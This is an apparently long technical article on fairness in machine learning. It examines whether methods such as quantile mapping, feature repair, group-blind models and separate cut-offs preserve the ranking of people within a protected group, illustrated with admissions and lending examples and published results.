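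This doesn't obviously harm the group as a whole. When Dina takes Clara's place, the number of women admitted stays the same, and Dina gains what Clara loses. But passing over the best women can lead to the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues describe, even if nobody intends it. Clara also loses a place that she would have kept under the same policy if she were a man.

When several quotas apply, protecting the order within groups lowers the total score of the selection. In the medical data, the quotas alone reduced that score by 28% to 34% of the best possible total. Spreading the disruption to the order more evenly between groups reduced it by another 1 to 7 percentage points. In a second test, on a ranking of 51 computer science departments, the quotas reduced the total by 11% to 20%, and the balancing reduced it by up to 9 points more. The balancing did not restore the order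 in every case, and in the medical data it made the selection of white people less faithful to their original order.

With overlapping quotas, the protection argument supports sharing out the unavoidable reordering, which is a weaker requirement than Definition 8. With a quota for only one attribute, a university that wants the highest total score has no reason to skip a group's best candidates. Strong candidates can still lose out if the university uses a group-blind model, which does not receive the protected attribute when it makes a prediction.

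### When order matters less

All four arguments lose force when two people's scores are close. Suppose each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 points, and the university knows nothing else about the applicants. The chance that the person who is ahead by $d$ points really is better is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A lead of 10 points is right about 92% of the time, but a lead of one point is right only about 56% of the time. Definition 8 protects both leads equally. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their quantile-based correction cannot distinguish noise from signal. A university has to break near-ties somehow, and the original order is one way to do it, but a lottery would be almost as accurate.

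A policy may also be intended to reorder people within a group. Roemer notes that many American universities have replaced race with socio-economic disadvantage in their admissions policies. Giving extra credit to poor applicants will move some of them past richer applicants of the same race. That violates order preservation if the groups are races, but if the groups are rich and poor, giving every poor applicant the same bonus satisfies it. Choosing the groups therefore involves judging which disadvantages deserve correction.

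Some theories of justice accept even more disruption. *Fairness in Ranking* describes an approach, based on the philosopher John Rawls, that distributes places to make people's future prospects more equal, even if this means some "unfairness" in the current competition. This approach allows a university to put a group's long-term prospects before one applicant's claim to her rank, though it gives the university no reason to reorder people at random.

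### What people think

No published survey or experiment appears to have asked people affected by algorithms whether they care about order within their own group. The questions in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) include whether people with similar qualifications have the same chance of being hired and whether different demographic groups do. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) varied whether an algorithm's decision favoured the participant and whether its error rates differed between groups. Neither study required participants to consider a case like Clara and Dina's.

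The closest evidence comes from experiments about money. In *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, Xie, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to accept or reject transfers that would reduce inequality between others. Adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed who was richer. This aversion was exceptionally strong among nomadic Tibetan herders. Children developed it between the ages of six and seven, about two years after they developed a dislike of inequality.

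People seem less attached to a ranking they consider unfair, and fairness corrections usually start from a suspicion of bias. In *Rank reversal aversion and fairness in hierarchies*, participants read 12 scenarios in which they could move resources from a higher-ranked person to a lower-ranked one. They were more willing to reverse the ranks when the hierarchy seemed unfair. Personal stakes also matter, as the title of *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution* indicates. An applicant in Dina's position might therefore welcome a swap that she would reject as a bystander.

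## How can groups be equalised without reordering their members?

A university can equalise men's and women's scores and keep the order within each group by quantile mapping, which replaces a score with the value at the same quantile of a distribution common to all groups. Let $F_a$ be the cumulative distribution function of group $a$ and $G$ that of the common target. A member of group $a$ with score $s$ then gets the corrected score

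$$c = G^{-1}(F_a(s)).$$

Here $F_a$ gives the person's within-group quantile, and $G^{-1}$ gives the target's score at that quantile. Suppose the men's scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, the women's from 30 to 70, and the target's from 45 to 85. A woman with 60 and a man with 90 are each three quarters of the way up their group's range, so both get the score three quarters of the way up the target's range, which is 75.

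The groups end up equal because quantiles have the same distribution in each group. Half of the women are at or below quantile 0.5, and so are half of the men. The order within each group stays the same because both steps turn higher inputs into higher outputs.

### Why no other correction does both

Once the university has chosen a target distribution, quantile mapping is the only correction that reaches it without changing the order within groups. The proof is short if scores are continuous, so that exact ties make up no measurable share of any group, and if the target has no gaps. Suppose a correction gives every group the distribution $G$ and strictly preserves order. Members of a group with equal scores then stay tied, and those with higher scores stay ahead, so the corrected score in group $a$ is a strictly increasing function $h_a(s)$ of the original score $s$.

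Now take a woman with score $s$. Preserving order keeps her within-group quantile at $F_a(s)$. Because the corrected scores follow $G$, that quantile also equals $G(h_a(s))$. Therefore

$$G(h_a(s)) = F_a(s), \quad \text{so} \quad h_a(s) = G^{-1}(F_a(s)).$$

Any algorithm that satisfies both demographic parity and Definition 8 must therefore give the same score to a man and a woman at the same within-group quantile. The university can still choose $G$, which determines how high and how spread out the scores are.

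In small groups the two requirements can conflict. Three women with different scores must keep three different scores, each held by a third of the group, while two men with different scores must keep two, each held by half. These distributions can't match, so exact parity requires either ties or a lottery. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues, 2018) handles unequal group sizes in a data set by splitting people into several weighted copies. The middle woman would become two half-weight copies, one matched with the lower man and one with the higher man. This is harmless in data for training a model, but in an admissions decision it would mean drawing her score at random. The problem nearly disappears when each group has thousands of people.

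### Two simple formulas

Rosenblatt and Witter use the scores of the whole population as the target. Their text correctly describes the method as moving a person from a position in their group to the same position in the full population. However, the pseudocode in their Listing 2 inverts the wrong function. It gives $\text{CDF}(\text{CDF}_a^{-1}(y))$, where $\text{CDF}$ is the population's distribution function and $\text{CDF}_a$ is the group's. The input to $\text{CDF}_a^{-1}$ must be a share between 0 and 1, but $y$ is a score such as 60, and $\text{CDF}$ returns a share when the university needs a score. The formula should be $\text{CDF}^{-1}(\text{CDF}_a(y))$.

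Their Listing 1 is a shortcut for normally distributed scores. It measures how many standard deviations a person is from their group's mean $\mu_a$ and puts them equally far from the population mean $\mu$:

$$c = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{s - \mu_a}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the group and the population. This keeps the order whatever the data look like, because it only shifts and stretches each group's scores. It produces parity only if the groups' distributions have the same shape.

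Accuracy fell modestly in Rosenblatt and Witter's law-school data, where a linear model without fairness constraints had a root mean squared error of 0.881. Listing 1 raised the error to 0.919 and Listing 2 to 0.921, an increase of 4% to 5%.

### Repairing test scores

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* applies quantile mapping to a model's inputs and calls this "repair". In its example, which uses invented SAT scores, the men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, and the women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100. Each quantile of the target distribution is the median of the groups' values at that quantile. For two groups, this is the midpoint, so the target distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 475 + 2 × 75 = 625.

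The original caption puts these students at the 95th percentile, but two standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution is about the 97.7th. Students at the 95th percentile would have about 482 and 714, and both would get 598.

Moving everyone all the way to the target is full repair. A user who wants to lose less information can stop part of the way, at a fraction $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Geometric repair does this with the scores themselves:

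$$c = (1-\lambda)\,s + \lambda\, G^{-1}(F_a(s)).$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the man with 500 gets 562.5 and the woman with 750 gets 687.5, which halves the gap between them. The formula preserves the order within each group because it averages two quantities that both rise with the original score.

Combinatorial repair instead moves people by rank. It sorts the values that the different groups have at a person's quantile and moves the person a fraction $\lambda$ of the places towards the median value. This can reverse the order of two members of a group when their group's rank differs between their quantiles. Suppose there are five groups, $\lambda$ is 0.5, and Eva and Fay belong to the same group, with scores of 40 and 41. At Eva's quantile, the other groups have values of 30, 60, 70 and 80. Eva is one place below the median, so she moves up half a place, which rounds to one, and gets 60.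 At Fay's slightly higher quantile, the other groups have values of 45, 61, 71 and 81. Fay is two places below the median, so she moves up one place and gets 45, which puts her 15 points behind Eva.

Geometric repair avoids such reversals, but it may do little to hide who belongs to which group. In an example from Del Barrio and colleagues, the men's scores run evenly from 70 to 71 and the women's from 49 to 50. Even after 95% of a full repair, the ranges remain separate, and anyone can still tell the men from the women by their scores. Del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose random repair, which gives each person the fully repaired value with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. This limits how well anyone can infer a person's group, but it can reorder members of the same group. For example, if two women score 60 and 55 and full repair would add 15 points to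 each, they change places when only the one with 55 gets the increase.

Full repair reduced classifiers' accuracy by very different amounts on different data sets. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* measures usefulness as a classifier's average accuracy on the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. When the task was to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, full repair by gender lowered this score from about 74% to 72%. On German credit records, full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%. Repairing the income data for both race and gender lowered the score about as much as whichever of the two separate repairs lowered it more, probably because each subgroup was still large.

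The software for these tests was also less strict than the theory. It divided every group into as many quantile buckets as the smallest group had members, and gave everyone in a bucket the same value. In larger groups, this creates ties that violate Definition 8.

### Why the final score needs correcting

Repairing each input separately keeps the order of a group's members on every input, but can still change their order on the final score. Suppose a model adds two features, each with a mean of 0. The first feature has a standard deviation of 3 in one group and 1 in two other groups. The second feature has the same distribution in every group. P and Q both belong to the first group.

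| | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, before repair | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Q, before repair | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| P, after repair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q, after repair | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

P leads before the repair. If the features are normally distributed, the median target gives the first feature a standard deviation of 1 in every group, so P's value of 3 on that feature becomes 1 and Q leads. Their ranks within their group stay the same on both features, but P's lead depended on the first feature, which counts for less in their group after the repair.

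A model trained on the repaired data could restore P's lead by giving the first feature three times the weight. But it would use the same weight in the groups that needed no repair, where it would rank someone with (1, 0) ahead of someone with (0, 2.5), reversing their original order.

Del Barrio and colleagues extend repair to several features at once, moving each person's whole profile so that the groups' combined distributions match. This removes group differences in how features relate to each other, which can remain when each feature is repaired separately. But P can still undergo the same reversal, because moving two independent, normally distributed features jointly amounts to rescaling each one. A university that wants to keep the order of the final score should therefore apply quantile mapping to that score.

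### Choosing the target

Any target $G$ preserves order, but some change people's scores more than others. Chzhen and colleagues proved which target minimises the average squared change from the most accurate unconstrained prediction. Their proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

The first is that reordering is wasteful. Suppose two women have scores $a < b$ and the corrected scores available to them are $u < v$. Giving the higher score to the woman who was behind raises the total squared change by

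$$2(b-a)(v-u),$$

which is always positive. For Clara and Dina, keeping the order means that each moves by 15 points, for a total of 225 + 225 = 450. Under the swap Clara moves by 5 points and Dina by 35, for a total of 25 + 1,225 = 1,250. The best parity correction therefore preserves order without anyone having to ask for it.

What remains is to choose one common value at each quantile. Let $Q_a(u)$ be the score at quantile $u$ in group $a$, and let $p_a$ be that group's share of the population. The value that minimises the weighted squared distance to all the groups' scores is their weighted average, so the target is

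$$G^{-1}(u) = \sum_a p_a\, Q_a(u).$$

In the example of the four applicants, this target gives Alan and Clara 75 and Boris and Dina 55, with an average squared change of 225. Rosenblatt and Witter's target, the distribution of all four scores, gives Alan and Clara 90 and Boris and Dina 60. Both targets preserve the order within each group and achieve parity, but the average squared change under the second is 350.

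Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, describe order preservation as an immediate consequence of this formula. This property depends on the model having each person's group as an input, and they prove that the best group-blind model generally does not preserve order.

Because of the weights, a small group moves further than a large one. In Chzhen and colleagues' salary example, suppose the majority makes up 80% of staff and that, at some rank, the market pays its members $60,000 and minority members $50,000. After equalisation, both get $58,000. Chzhen and colleagues point out that paying one person from each group now costs more ($116,000 instead of $110,000), but the total wage bill doesn't rise. If the gap is the same at every rank in a firm of 100 people, 80 of them lose $2,000 each and 20 gain $8,000 each.

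### What averaged quantiles cost

Chzhen and colleagues tested their correction on five data sets. To measure disparity, they compared the share of each group at or below each score and took the largest difference between groups. The table gives their results for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees.

| Prediction task | Protected attribute | Squared error, before → after | Increase in error | Largest gap, before → after |
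|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | Race | 0.020 → 0.033 | 65% | 0.45 → 0.08 |
| Law-school grades | Race | 0.046 → 0.064 | 39% | 0.11 → 0.02 |
| Grades in a US youth survey | Race | 0.055 → 0.070 | 27% | 0.55 → 0.03 |
| Final grades in two Portuguese schools | Gender | 3.59 → 4.18 | 16% | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| First-semester university grades | Gender | 1.31 → 1.49 | 14% | 0.10 → 0.01 |

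For random forests, the correction had about 12% more error on average and about 53% less disparity than the strongest competing method. The increase in error for law-school grades is surprisingly large, given how little the groups differed at the start. Some of it probably comes from estimating the quantiles and from the tuning procedure, which traded a little accuracy for smaller gaps. All these errors measure distance from recorded outcomes, so if those outcomes are biased, part of the error is the intended effect of the correction.

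The method estimates each group's quantiles from a reference sample, which needs no recorded outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, however bad the original model is, the expected gap between two groups is at most $6/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller group's sample. With 3,600 people in that sample, the bound is about 0.1.

The practical version preserves order slightly less well than the formula. It adds a tiny random number to each score to break ties, because the parity guarantee requires continuous scores. Two women with identical scores may then get different corrected scores, which violates Definition 8. The method can also create new ties, because it uses only half the reference sample for ranking. If the sample includes 200 women, a new applicant can land in one of about 100 positions, and everyone in the same position gets the same corrected score.

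### Separate cut-offs for yes-or-no decisions

A university that only has to accept or reject people can leave their scores alone and use a different cut-off for each group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, defines the method as accepting a person from group $a$ when

$$f(x) \ge \tau_a,$$

where $f(x)$ is the person's score and $\tau_a$ the group's cut-off. Any choice of cut-offs preserves order in the weak sense, because nobody gets in ahead of a higher scorer from their own group.

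Demographic parity requires each group's cut-off to be at the same quantile. If men's scores run evenly from 60 to 100 and women's from 30 to 70, accepting the top 30% of each group means cut-offs of 88 for men and 58 for women. A single cut-off of 73 on the averaged-quantile scores would accept the same people. Divol and Gaucher cite a proof that, when the model knows each person's group, applying one cut-off to these scores gives the most accurate yes-or-no decisions under demographic parity.

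A Texas rule works in a similar way without using race. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* notes that the University of Texas admits the top 10% of every high-school class in the state, which gives each school its own cut-off. The rule preserves the order within each school but not within each racial group, since a student just outside the top 10% at a strong school can lose a place to a weaker student of the same race from another school.

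The review also describes a method that changes decisions only for people whose scores fall in a band around the cut-off. If it accepts every woman in the band and rejects every man, the effect is the same as lowering the cut-off for women and raising it for men, so the order within each group is preserved. If it accepts only some of the women, it can break that order by accepting a woman who scored 52 and rejecting one who scored 58.

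### When other objectives allow an order-preserving optimum

Staying close to the original scores is only one objective. A lender may want to maximise profit, and a hospital may want to prevent as many complications as possible within a budget. Hu and colleagues studied omnipredictors, which a user can adapt to many such objectives and constraints without retraining. They worked out when the best decision rule can preserve order.

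The proof starts with any rule that meets the constraint. The next step is to find two levels of predicted success in the same group where the higher level gets worse treatment. One level is given the other's treatment, and the other level's treatment is then adjusted so that the constraint still holds. If the objective rewards accepting people who succeed, this never makes the result worse. Repeating the step removes all such reversals.

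The result has two versions. The first allows one constraint per group, which may depend on who succeeds, and requires the objective to be convex, a technical condition that makes it safe to average two treatments. The second, which covers budgets and demographic parity, allows several constraints per group, provided they do not depend on outcomes. Equalised odds requires equal acceptance rates across groups both among people who would succeed and among people who would fail. Neither version covers it, because it places two outcome-dependent constraints on each group.

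Some constraints make reversals unavoidable. Suppose a regulator awards a lender one point for every loan to a woman, deducts two points for every loan that a woman repays, and requires a positive total. A loan to a woman with a 90% chance of repaying adds −0.8 points on average, and a loan to a woman with a 10% chance adds 0.8. To comply, the lender must favour women who are likely to default. The rule is unrealistic, but it has the feature that Hu and colleagues warn about, because it encourages lending in general while discouraging loans to people who repay.

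To make sure that higher predictions go with higher success rates, Hu and colleagues merge prediction levels that are very close together or contain few people, which creates new ties.

### Correcting only part of the range

Full parity changes everyone's score, including those of people with no chance of a place. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity only above a threshold $\alpha$. The user also chooses the share $p$ of each group that should end up at or below it. The corrected score of a person at within-group quantile $u$ is

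$$c = \begin{cases} \min\{\alpha,\, Q_a(u)\} & \text{if } u \le p, \\ \max\{\alpha,\, \sum_b p_b Q_b(u)\} & \text{if } u > p. \end{cases}$$

People above quantile $p$ get the averaged-quantile score. Everyone else keeps their original score, capped at $\alpha$.

Suppose again that men's scores run from 60 to 100 and women's from 30 to 70, in groups of equal size, and let $\alpha$ be 65 and $p$ one half. The top half of each group then gets scores between 65 and 85. The lower half of the women keep their scores of 30 to 50. Men with scores from 60 to 65 also keep theirs, but all the men between 65 and 80 get exactly 65. No two people in the same group change places, so the correction preserves order in the weak sense, but it fails Definition 8 because more than a third of the men are now tied.

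In return, scores change less, with an average squared change of about 127 in this example, compared with 225 under full parity. Le Nhat and colleagues found the same pattern in data on law-school grades, crime rates and Californian house prices. As they extended parity to more of the range, error rose from the level of the uncorrected model towards that of Chzhen and colleagues' full correction.

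In another recent method, Generali Lince and colleagues average the groups' distributions separately for each value of an additional variable, which keeps the order only among group members who share that value. Suppose the variable were the type of school, and women trailed men by 4 points at one type and by 20 at the other. With equal numbers of men and women, women from the first type of school would gain 2 points and women from the second would gain 10. Two women from the same type of school would stay in order, but a woman with 60 from the first type would get 62 and fall behind a woman with 55 from the second, who would get 65, though the university could explain the reversal by the difference in school type.

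## Which fairness methods reorder people, and by how much?

Quantile mapping and separate cut-offs keep the order within each group because they use a person's group to work out the correction. Developers often can't use group membership, because the law may forbid it or because they don't know people's groups when the model makes its predictions. A group-blind model doesn't know which applicants are women, so it can raise women's scores only by giving more weight to features that are common among women and less to features that are common among men. This helps some women more than others, so it can move one woman past another.

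### Hair length and job offers

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) demonstrates the problem with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The men have 11 years of experience on average and the women 5. Past employers looked only at experience, so an applicant with 10.2 years had a 50% chance of being hired and one with 12 years had a 99% chance. The women also have longer hair, which made no difference to past hiring. (The formulas printed in the paper give the longer-haired group more experience, which contradicts the text and looks like a slip.)

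Lipton and colleagues trained a model on 70% of these cases with a published method that uses sex during training but not for predictions. On the remaining cases, the model reached nearly equal hiring rates for men and women by combining experience with hair length. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, and several less experienced men gained offers because theirs was long.

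Suppose a model gives one point per year of experience and 0.3 points per unit of hair length, which runs from 0 to 35 in the simulation. A woman with 13 years of experience and a hair length of 4 scores 14.2. A woman with 9 years of experience and a hair length of 20 scores 15, so she ranks above the first woman despite having four fewer years of experience.

This model lacks what Lipton and colleagues call "rational ordering". That property is essentially the criterion for final decisions in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, under which an employer accepts each group's most promising members first.

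Few employers would knowingly use hair length in a model, so Lipton and colleagues also studied the records of about 9,000 real applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large American university. The records included faculty judgements of who was above the bar. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so the researchers added bias by changing 25% of the admitted women's records to rejections. They trained on half of the applicants and tested on the rest.

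The other features, such as country and research interests, revealed little about sex. A model trained to predict sex from them could distinguish a random woman from a random man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fairness method still relied on this weak correlation. Of the 43 applicants it newly rejected, five were women whose other features resembled those of male applicants, and many of those it newly accepted were men whose features resembled those of women.

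Five women is a small number in a test set of about 4,500 people, but there was no good reason to reject them. The researchers chose the altered records at random, so the bias cut every woman's recorded chance of admission by a quarter and left the women in the right order.

The reordering did not achieve much parity either. Before the correction, the women's admission rate was 71.4% of the men's. The group-blind method raised this figure to 77.6% and could not go higher. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

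### Why separate cut-offs are at least as accurate

Lipton and colleagues prove that the advantage of separate cut-offs is general. Suppose a group-blind rule accepts 30% of men and 20% of women. Now compare it with a rule that accepts the 30% of men and the 20% of women who have the highest probabilities of success. Both rules accept the same number of people from each group, so wherever they differ, the group-blind rule has replaced someone with a member of the same group who has a lower probability. If a share $s$ of the population lose their places through these replacements, the expected loss of accuracy is

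$$2s\,(\bar p_{\text{out}} - \bar p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\bar p_{\text{out}}$ is the average probability of the people who lose their places and $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ that of the people who replace them. The loss can't be negative, because the cut-offs had already selected the highest probabilities in each group.

For example, suppose one woman has a 90% chance of success, another has 60%, and there is one place. Accepting the first and rejecting the second gives 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 correct decisions on average, while accepting the second instead gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. The difference of 0.6 is twice the 0.3 gap between their chances because each replacement changes two decisions.

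The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows everyone's true probability, given both their features and their group. In practice, a model has to estimate these probabilities, and Lipton and colleagues warn that imbalanced or unrepresentative data can make this difficult. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the recorded outcomes, so the result is of little use if those records put members of a group in the wrong order.

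Tests on five public data sets mostly agreed with the theory. Lipton and colleagues compared the group-blind method with separate cut-offs at the accuracy the group-blind method had reached. When the task was to predict high incomes, women's rate of positive predictions was 31% of men's under an uncorrected model, 29% under the group-blind method and 53% under separate cut-offs. On the other four data sets, separate cut-offs made the groups' rates almost exactly equal, while the group-blind method did so only on a set of bank marketing records.

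Group-blind models do not always reorder people. If the other features reveal everyone's sex exactly, a flexible enough model can infer sex from them and, in effect, apply separate cut-offs to men and women. This preserves the order within each sex, but only because the model uses sex indirectly. Lipton and colleagues point out that this gives developers a reason to add features that predict sex, even if those features don't help predict the outcome.

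### Parity without group membership

Divol and Gaucher (2024) prove that, under two conditions, no group-blind score can both satisfy demographic parity and preserve the order given by the most accurate group-blind score, whatever method produces it. The conditions are that the most accurate score doesn't already satisfy parity and that every combination of features is possible in every group, so nobody's features reveal their group with certainty. Their definition of order preservation is strict and also rules out new ties.

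To see why, suppose a group-blind correction did preserve the order of women and the order of men. The original and corrected scores would rank women identically, so a table could convert each woman's corrected score back into her original score. A second table could do the same for men.

A man and a woman with the same features, such as ten years of experience and short hair, get the same original score and the same corrected score, because the model cannot distinguish them. Both tables must therefore have the same entry for their score. Since every combination of features can belong to either sex, the two tables are identical. Parity means that men's and women's corrected scores have the same distribution. Converting both back with the same table gives original scores that also share a distribution, so there was no gap to correct.

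This result covers every group-blind score that satisfies parity, including the most accurate one. It depends on ruling out new ties, because otherwise giving everyone the same score would count as preserving order. It also doesn't measure how many pairs change order.

Demographic parity is achievable without knowing people's groups. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) constructs a family of group-blind scores that satisfy it, but argues that its preferred example is unsuitable for real use.

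Divol and Gaucher also work out what the most accurate group-blind correction does. It depends on two numbers, the person's original score and a measure of how typical their features are of one group rather than the other. For yes-or-no decisions, the rule is to accept a person with features $x$ when

$$\eta(x) \ge y + \kappa\,\Delta(x).$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the estimated chance of success, $y$ is the ordinary cut-off, and $\Delta(x)$ is positive for features more typical of men and negative for features more typical of women. The constant $\kappa$ is set so that both groups have the same acceptance rate.

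Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, the ordinary cut-off is 0.50, and the adjusted cut-off runs from 0.40 for features that only women have to 0.60 for features that only men have. A woman whose features indicate an 80% chance of being male faces a cut-off of 0.56, while one whose features indicate an 80% chance of being female faces 0.44. If the first woman has a 55% chance of success and the second has a 45% chance, the university rejects the first and accepts the second.

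A rule like this nearly always fails Kim and colleagues' test for decisions, under which no group may include both someone who gains a place and someone who loses one. Divol and Gaucher prove that the most accurate group-blind rule fails whenever the correction both adds and removes acceptances.

### When knowing the group is not enough

Tools that use group membership can easily preserve the order within each group. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a re-ranker that researchers proposed for LinkedIn's job-candidate search. Like FA\*IR, it always picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from one of the groups, so nobody ranks below a lower scorer from their own group.

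Knowing the group doesn't prevent reordering if the fairness criterion itself requires it. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) show this in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* for equal precision, which requires the same share of accepted people to succeed in every group. The developers of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, relied partly on this criterion when they defended the tool against accusations of racial bias.

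Suppose a bank has to match a precision of 52.5%, and five applicants from one group have a 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 20% chance of repaying. Lending to all five gives a precision of 60%, which is too high. To lend to four of them and hit the target, the bank must refuse the applicant with the 90% chance.

Baumann and colleagues prove the general result for large groups when the number of loans is not fixed. If the required precision is above a group's average chance of success, the most profitable rule accepts everyone whose chance of success is above a cut-off, but if it is below that average, the rule accepts everyone below a cut-off and turns away the best candidates.

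In one simulation, each repaid loan earned the bank 7 and each default cost it 3, and precision (the share of accepted applicants who repay) had to be equal in both groups. When the groups were the same size, the most profitable rule accepted the strongest applicants in both. When the group with better repayment prospects was a tenth the size of the other, the most profitable common precision fell to 56%, below the smaller group's average repayment rate. The bank then did best by refusing that group's safest borrowers, because changing the larger group's cut-off would have cost it more.

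The regulator in the previous section awarded one point for each loan to a woman and deducted two for each loan repaid. Requiring a positive total under this seemingly unrealistic scheme is the same as requiring a precision below 50%. Equal precision can therefore impose this kind of limit on a group without anyone intending it.

A stricter criterion, sufficiency, also requires the people whom the bank rejects to have the same success rate in every group. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule under sufficiency breaks the order in all but one group. A cut-off that gives a group the right precision also determines how many of its members get loans, and therefore the success rate among those who don't. To match the other group on both rates, the bank has to change the number of loans without changing the precision. It could do this by tossing a coin for each person above a cut-off,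 but some people would then lose out to weaker candidates by chance.

### How much reordering researchers have measured

Goethals and colleagues measured how much seven common methods reorder people. They trained a neural network on each of five data sets, applied each method and compared the new scores with the original ones. The networks predicted high income in the Adult data set (48,842 people), reoffending in COMPAS (5,278 defendants), prestigious occupations in a Dutch census (60,420 people), passing the bar exam in Law (20,798 students) and mathematics results in Student (649 pupils).

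Four of the methods change a model's scores:

- Learning Fair Representations replaces each person's data with a new description that is supposed to hide their group and keep everything else.
- Disparate Impact Remover is the feature-by-feature repair from the previous section.
- Adversarial debiasing trains the model against a second model that tries to guess people's groups.
- The Meta Fair Classifier trains a model to satisfy whichever fairness measure the user chooses.

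The table shows Kendall's tau between the original and new scores. The first number in each cell is for the whole list, and the numbers in brackets are for the disadvantaged group and the other group.

| Data set | Fair Representations | Impact Remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta Fair Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.32 (0.00, 0.03) | 0.77 (0.73, 0.76) | 0.73 (0.78, 0.81) | 0.64 (0.64, 0.66) |
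| COMPAS | 0.41 (0.15, 0.53) | 0.92 (0.88, 0.96) | 0.81 (0.93, 0.95) | 0.91 (0.90, 0.94) |
| Dutch census | 0.36 (−0.01, 0.00) | 0.99 (0.99, 0.99) | 0.81 (0.81, 0.91) | 0.82 (0.85, 0.79) |
| Law | 0.57 (0.62, 0.52) | 0.87 (0.88, 0.86) | 0.91 (0.90, 0.91) | −0.76 (−0.87, −0.74) |
| Student | 0.22 (0.25, 0.22) | 0.89 (0.89, 0.89) | 0.52 (0.73, 0.68) | 0.78 (0.84, 0.79) |

Without ties, the share of pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$. The repair therefore reversed about one in seven pairs of women and one in eight pairs of men on Adult, even though it is designed to keep the order on every feature. This can happen when a model combines several repaired features, as in the example of P and Q. On the Dutch census, it reversed fewer than 1% of pairs within either group.

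More reordering didn't reliably bring more parity. On COMPAS, adversarial debiasing cut the gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions from 38 percentage points to 6. It reversed about 4% of pairs among African-American defendants and 3% among the others. The repair reversed about 6% and 2% of pairs, respectively, but left a gap of 33 points.

Learning Fair Representations did worst. On Adult, its agreement with the original order was close to zero within both groups, as it would be for random scores. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a high income scores above a randomly chosen person without one. Within each sex, it fell from more than 0.81 to about 0.50, the level expected by chance. Across the whole list it was still 0.62, which suggests that the scores kept little information except the difference between men and women, which the method was supposed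 to hide.

The method nevertheless came within half a percentage point of parity on Adult, because it predicted a high income for only 0.5% of people, although 24% had one. On the Dutch census, it achieved perfect parity by giving everybody the favourable prediction. Both models would have passed a check of group parity alone.

The most extreme figure in the table is −0.76, for the Meta Fair Classifier on Law, where about 88% of all pairs changed order. This looks like a technical fault, although Goethals and colleagues take it as a sign of how random the effects can be. The AUC was 0.122, so reversing the new scores would give 0.878, almost the same as the original model's 0.882. This suggests that the software had swapped the exam's pass and fail outcomes.

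### How far to trust these figures

Goethals and colleagues used default settings for every method and did not tune the neural networks. They say that ranking the methods by quality would take more data sets, more kinds of model and careful tuning. Their results show that reordering happens with widely used software, but are a poor guide to how much reordering a well-tuned system would cause.

Some of the reordering may come from training a new model rather than from making it fair. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points usually order some pairs differently, and the table doesn't measure how many. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives an idea of the scale. Among models of German credit risk whose error rates were within a tolerance of two percentage points, an average of 12% of predictions changed from one model to another. People close to the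 cut-off were affected most.

The original order may also be worse than the new one. On Adult, adversarial debiasing raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men, so the new order matched recorded incomes better in both groups. The repair also raised both AUCs. Because the reference network was untuned, some of the measured reordering could be correcting its ordinary mistakes.

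Goethals and colleagues therefore advise checking whether a method improves the ranking within each group. If it doesn't, and nobody suspects bias within groups, they recommend keeping the original model's ranking and using separate cut-offs for each group. They acknowledge that a decision-maker who can't use group membership may have to accept a worse ranking.

### Random flips and a tau of 1

The other three methods in the comparison have a tau of 1 on every data set because they change decisions without changing scores. A tau of 1 is a fair description of separate cut-offs, but it is misleading for a method called equalized odds postprocessing.

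That method calculates how many decisions have to change in each group to equalize the groups' error rates, then randomly picks whose decisions to change, regardless of their scores. It accepts some members of the disadvantaged group whom the original model rejected, and rejects some members of the other group whom the model accepted.

Suppose the university rejected 100 women and now accepts each of them with 20% probability. For any two of these women, the chance that the lower scorer gets in and the higher scorer does not is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, whether their scores are 48 and 47 or 48 and 12. The scores themselves don't change, so tau is 1 even though some women are rejected while others with far lower scores are accepted. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the people affected can differ each time the method runs.

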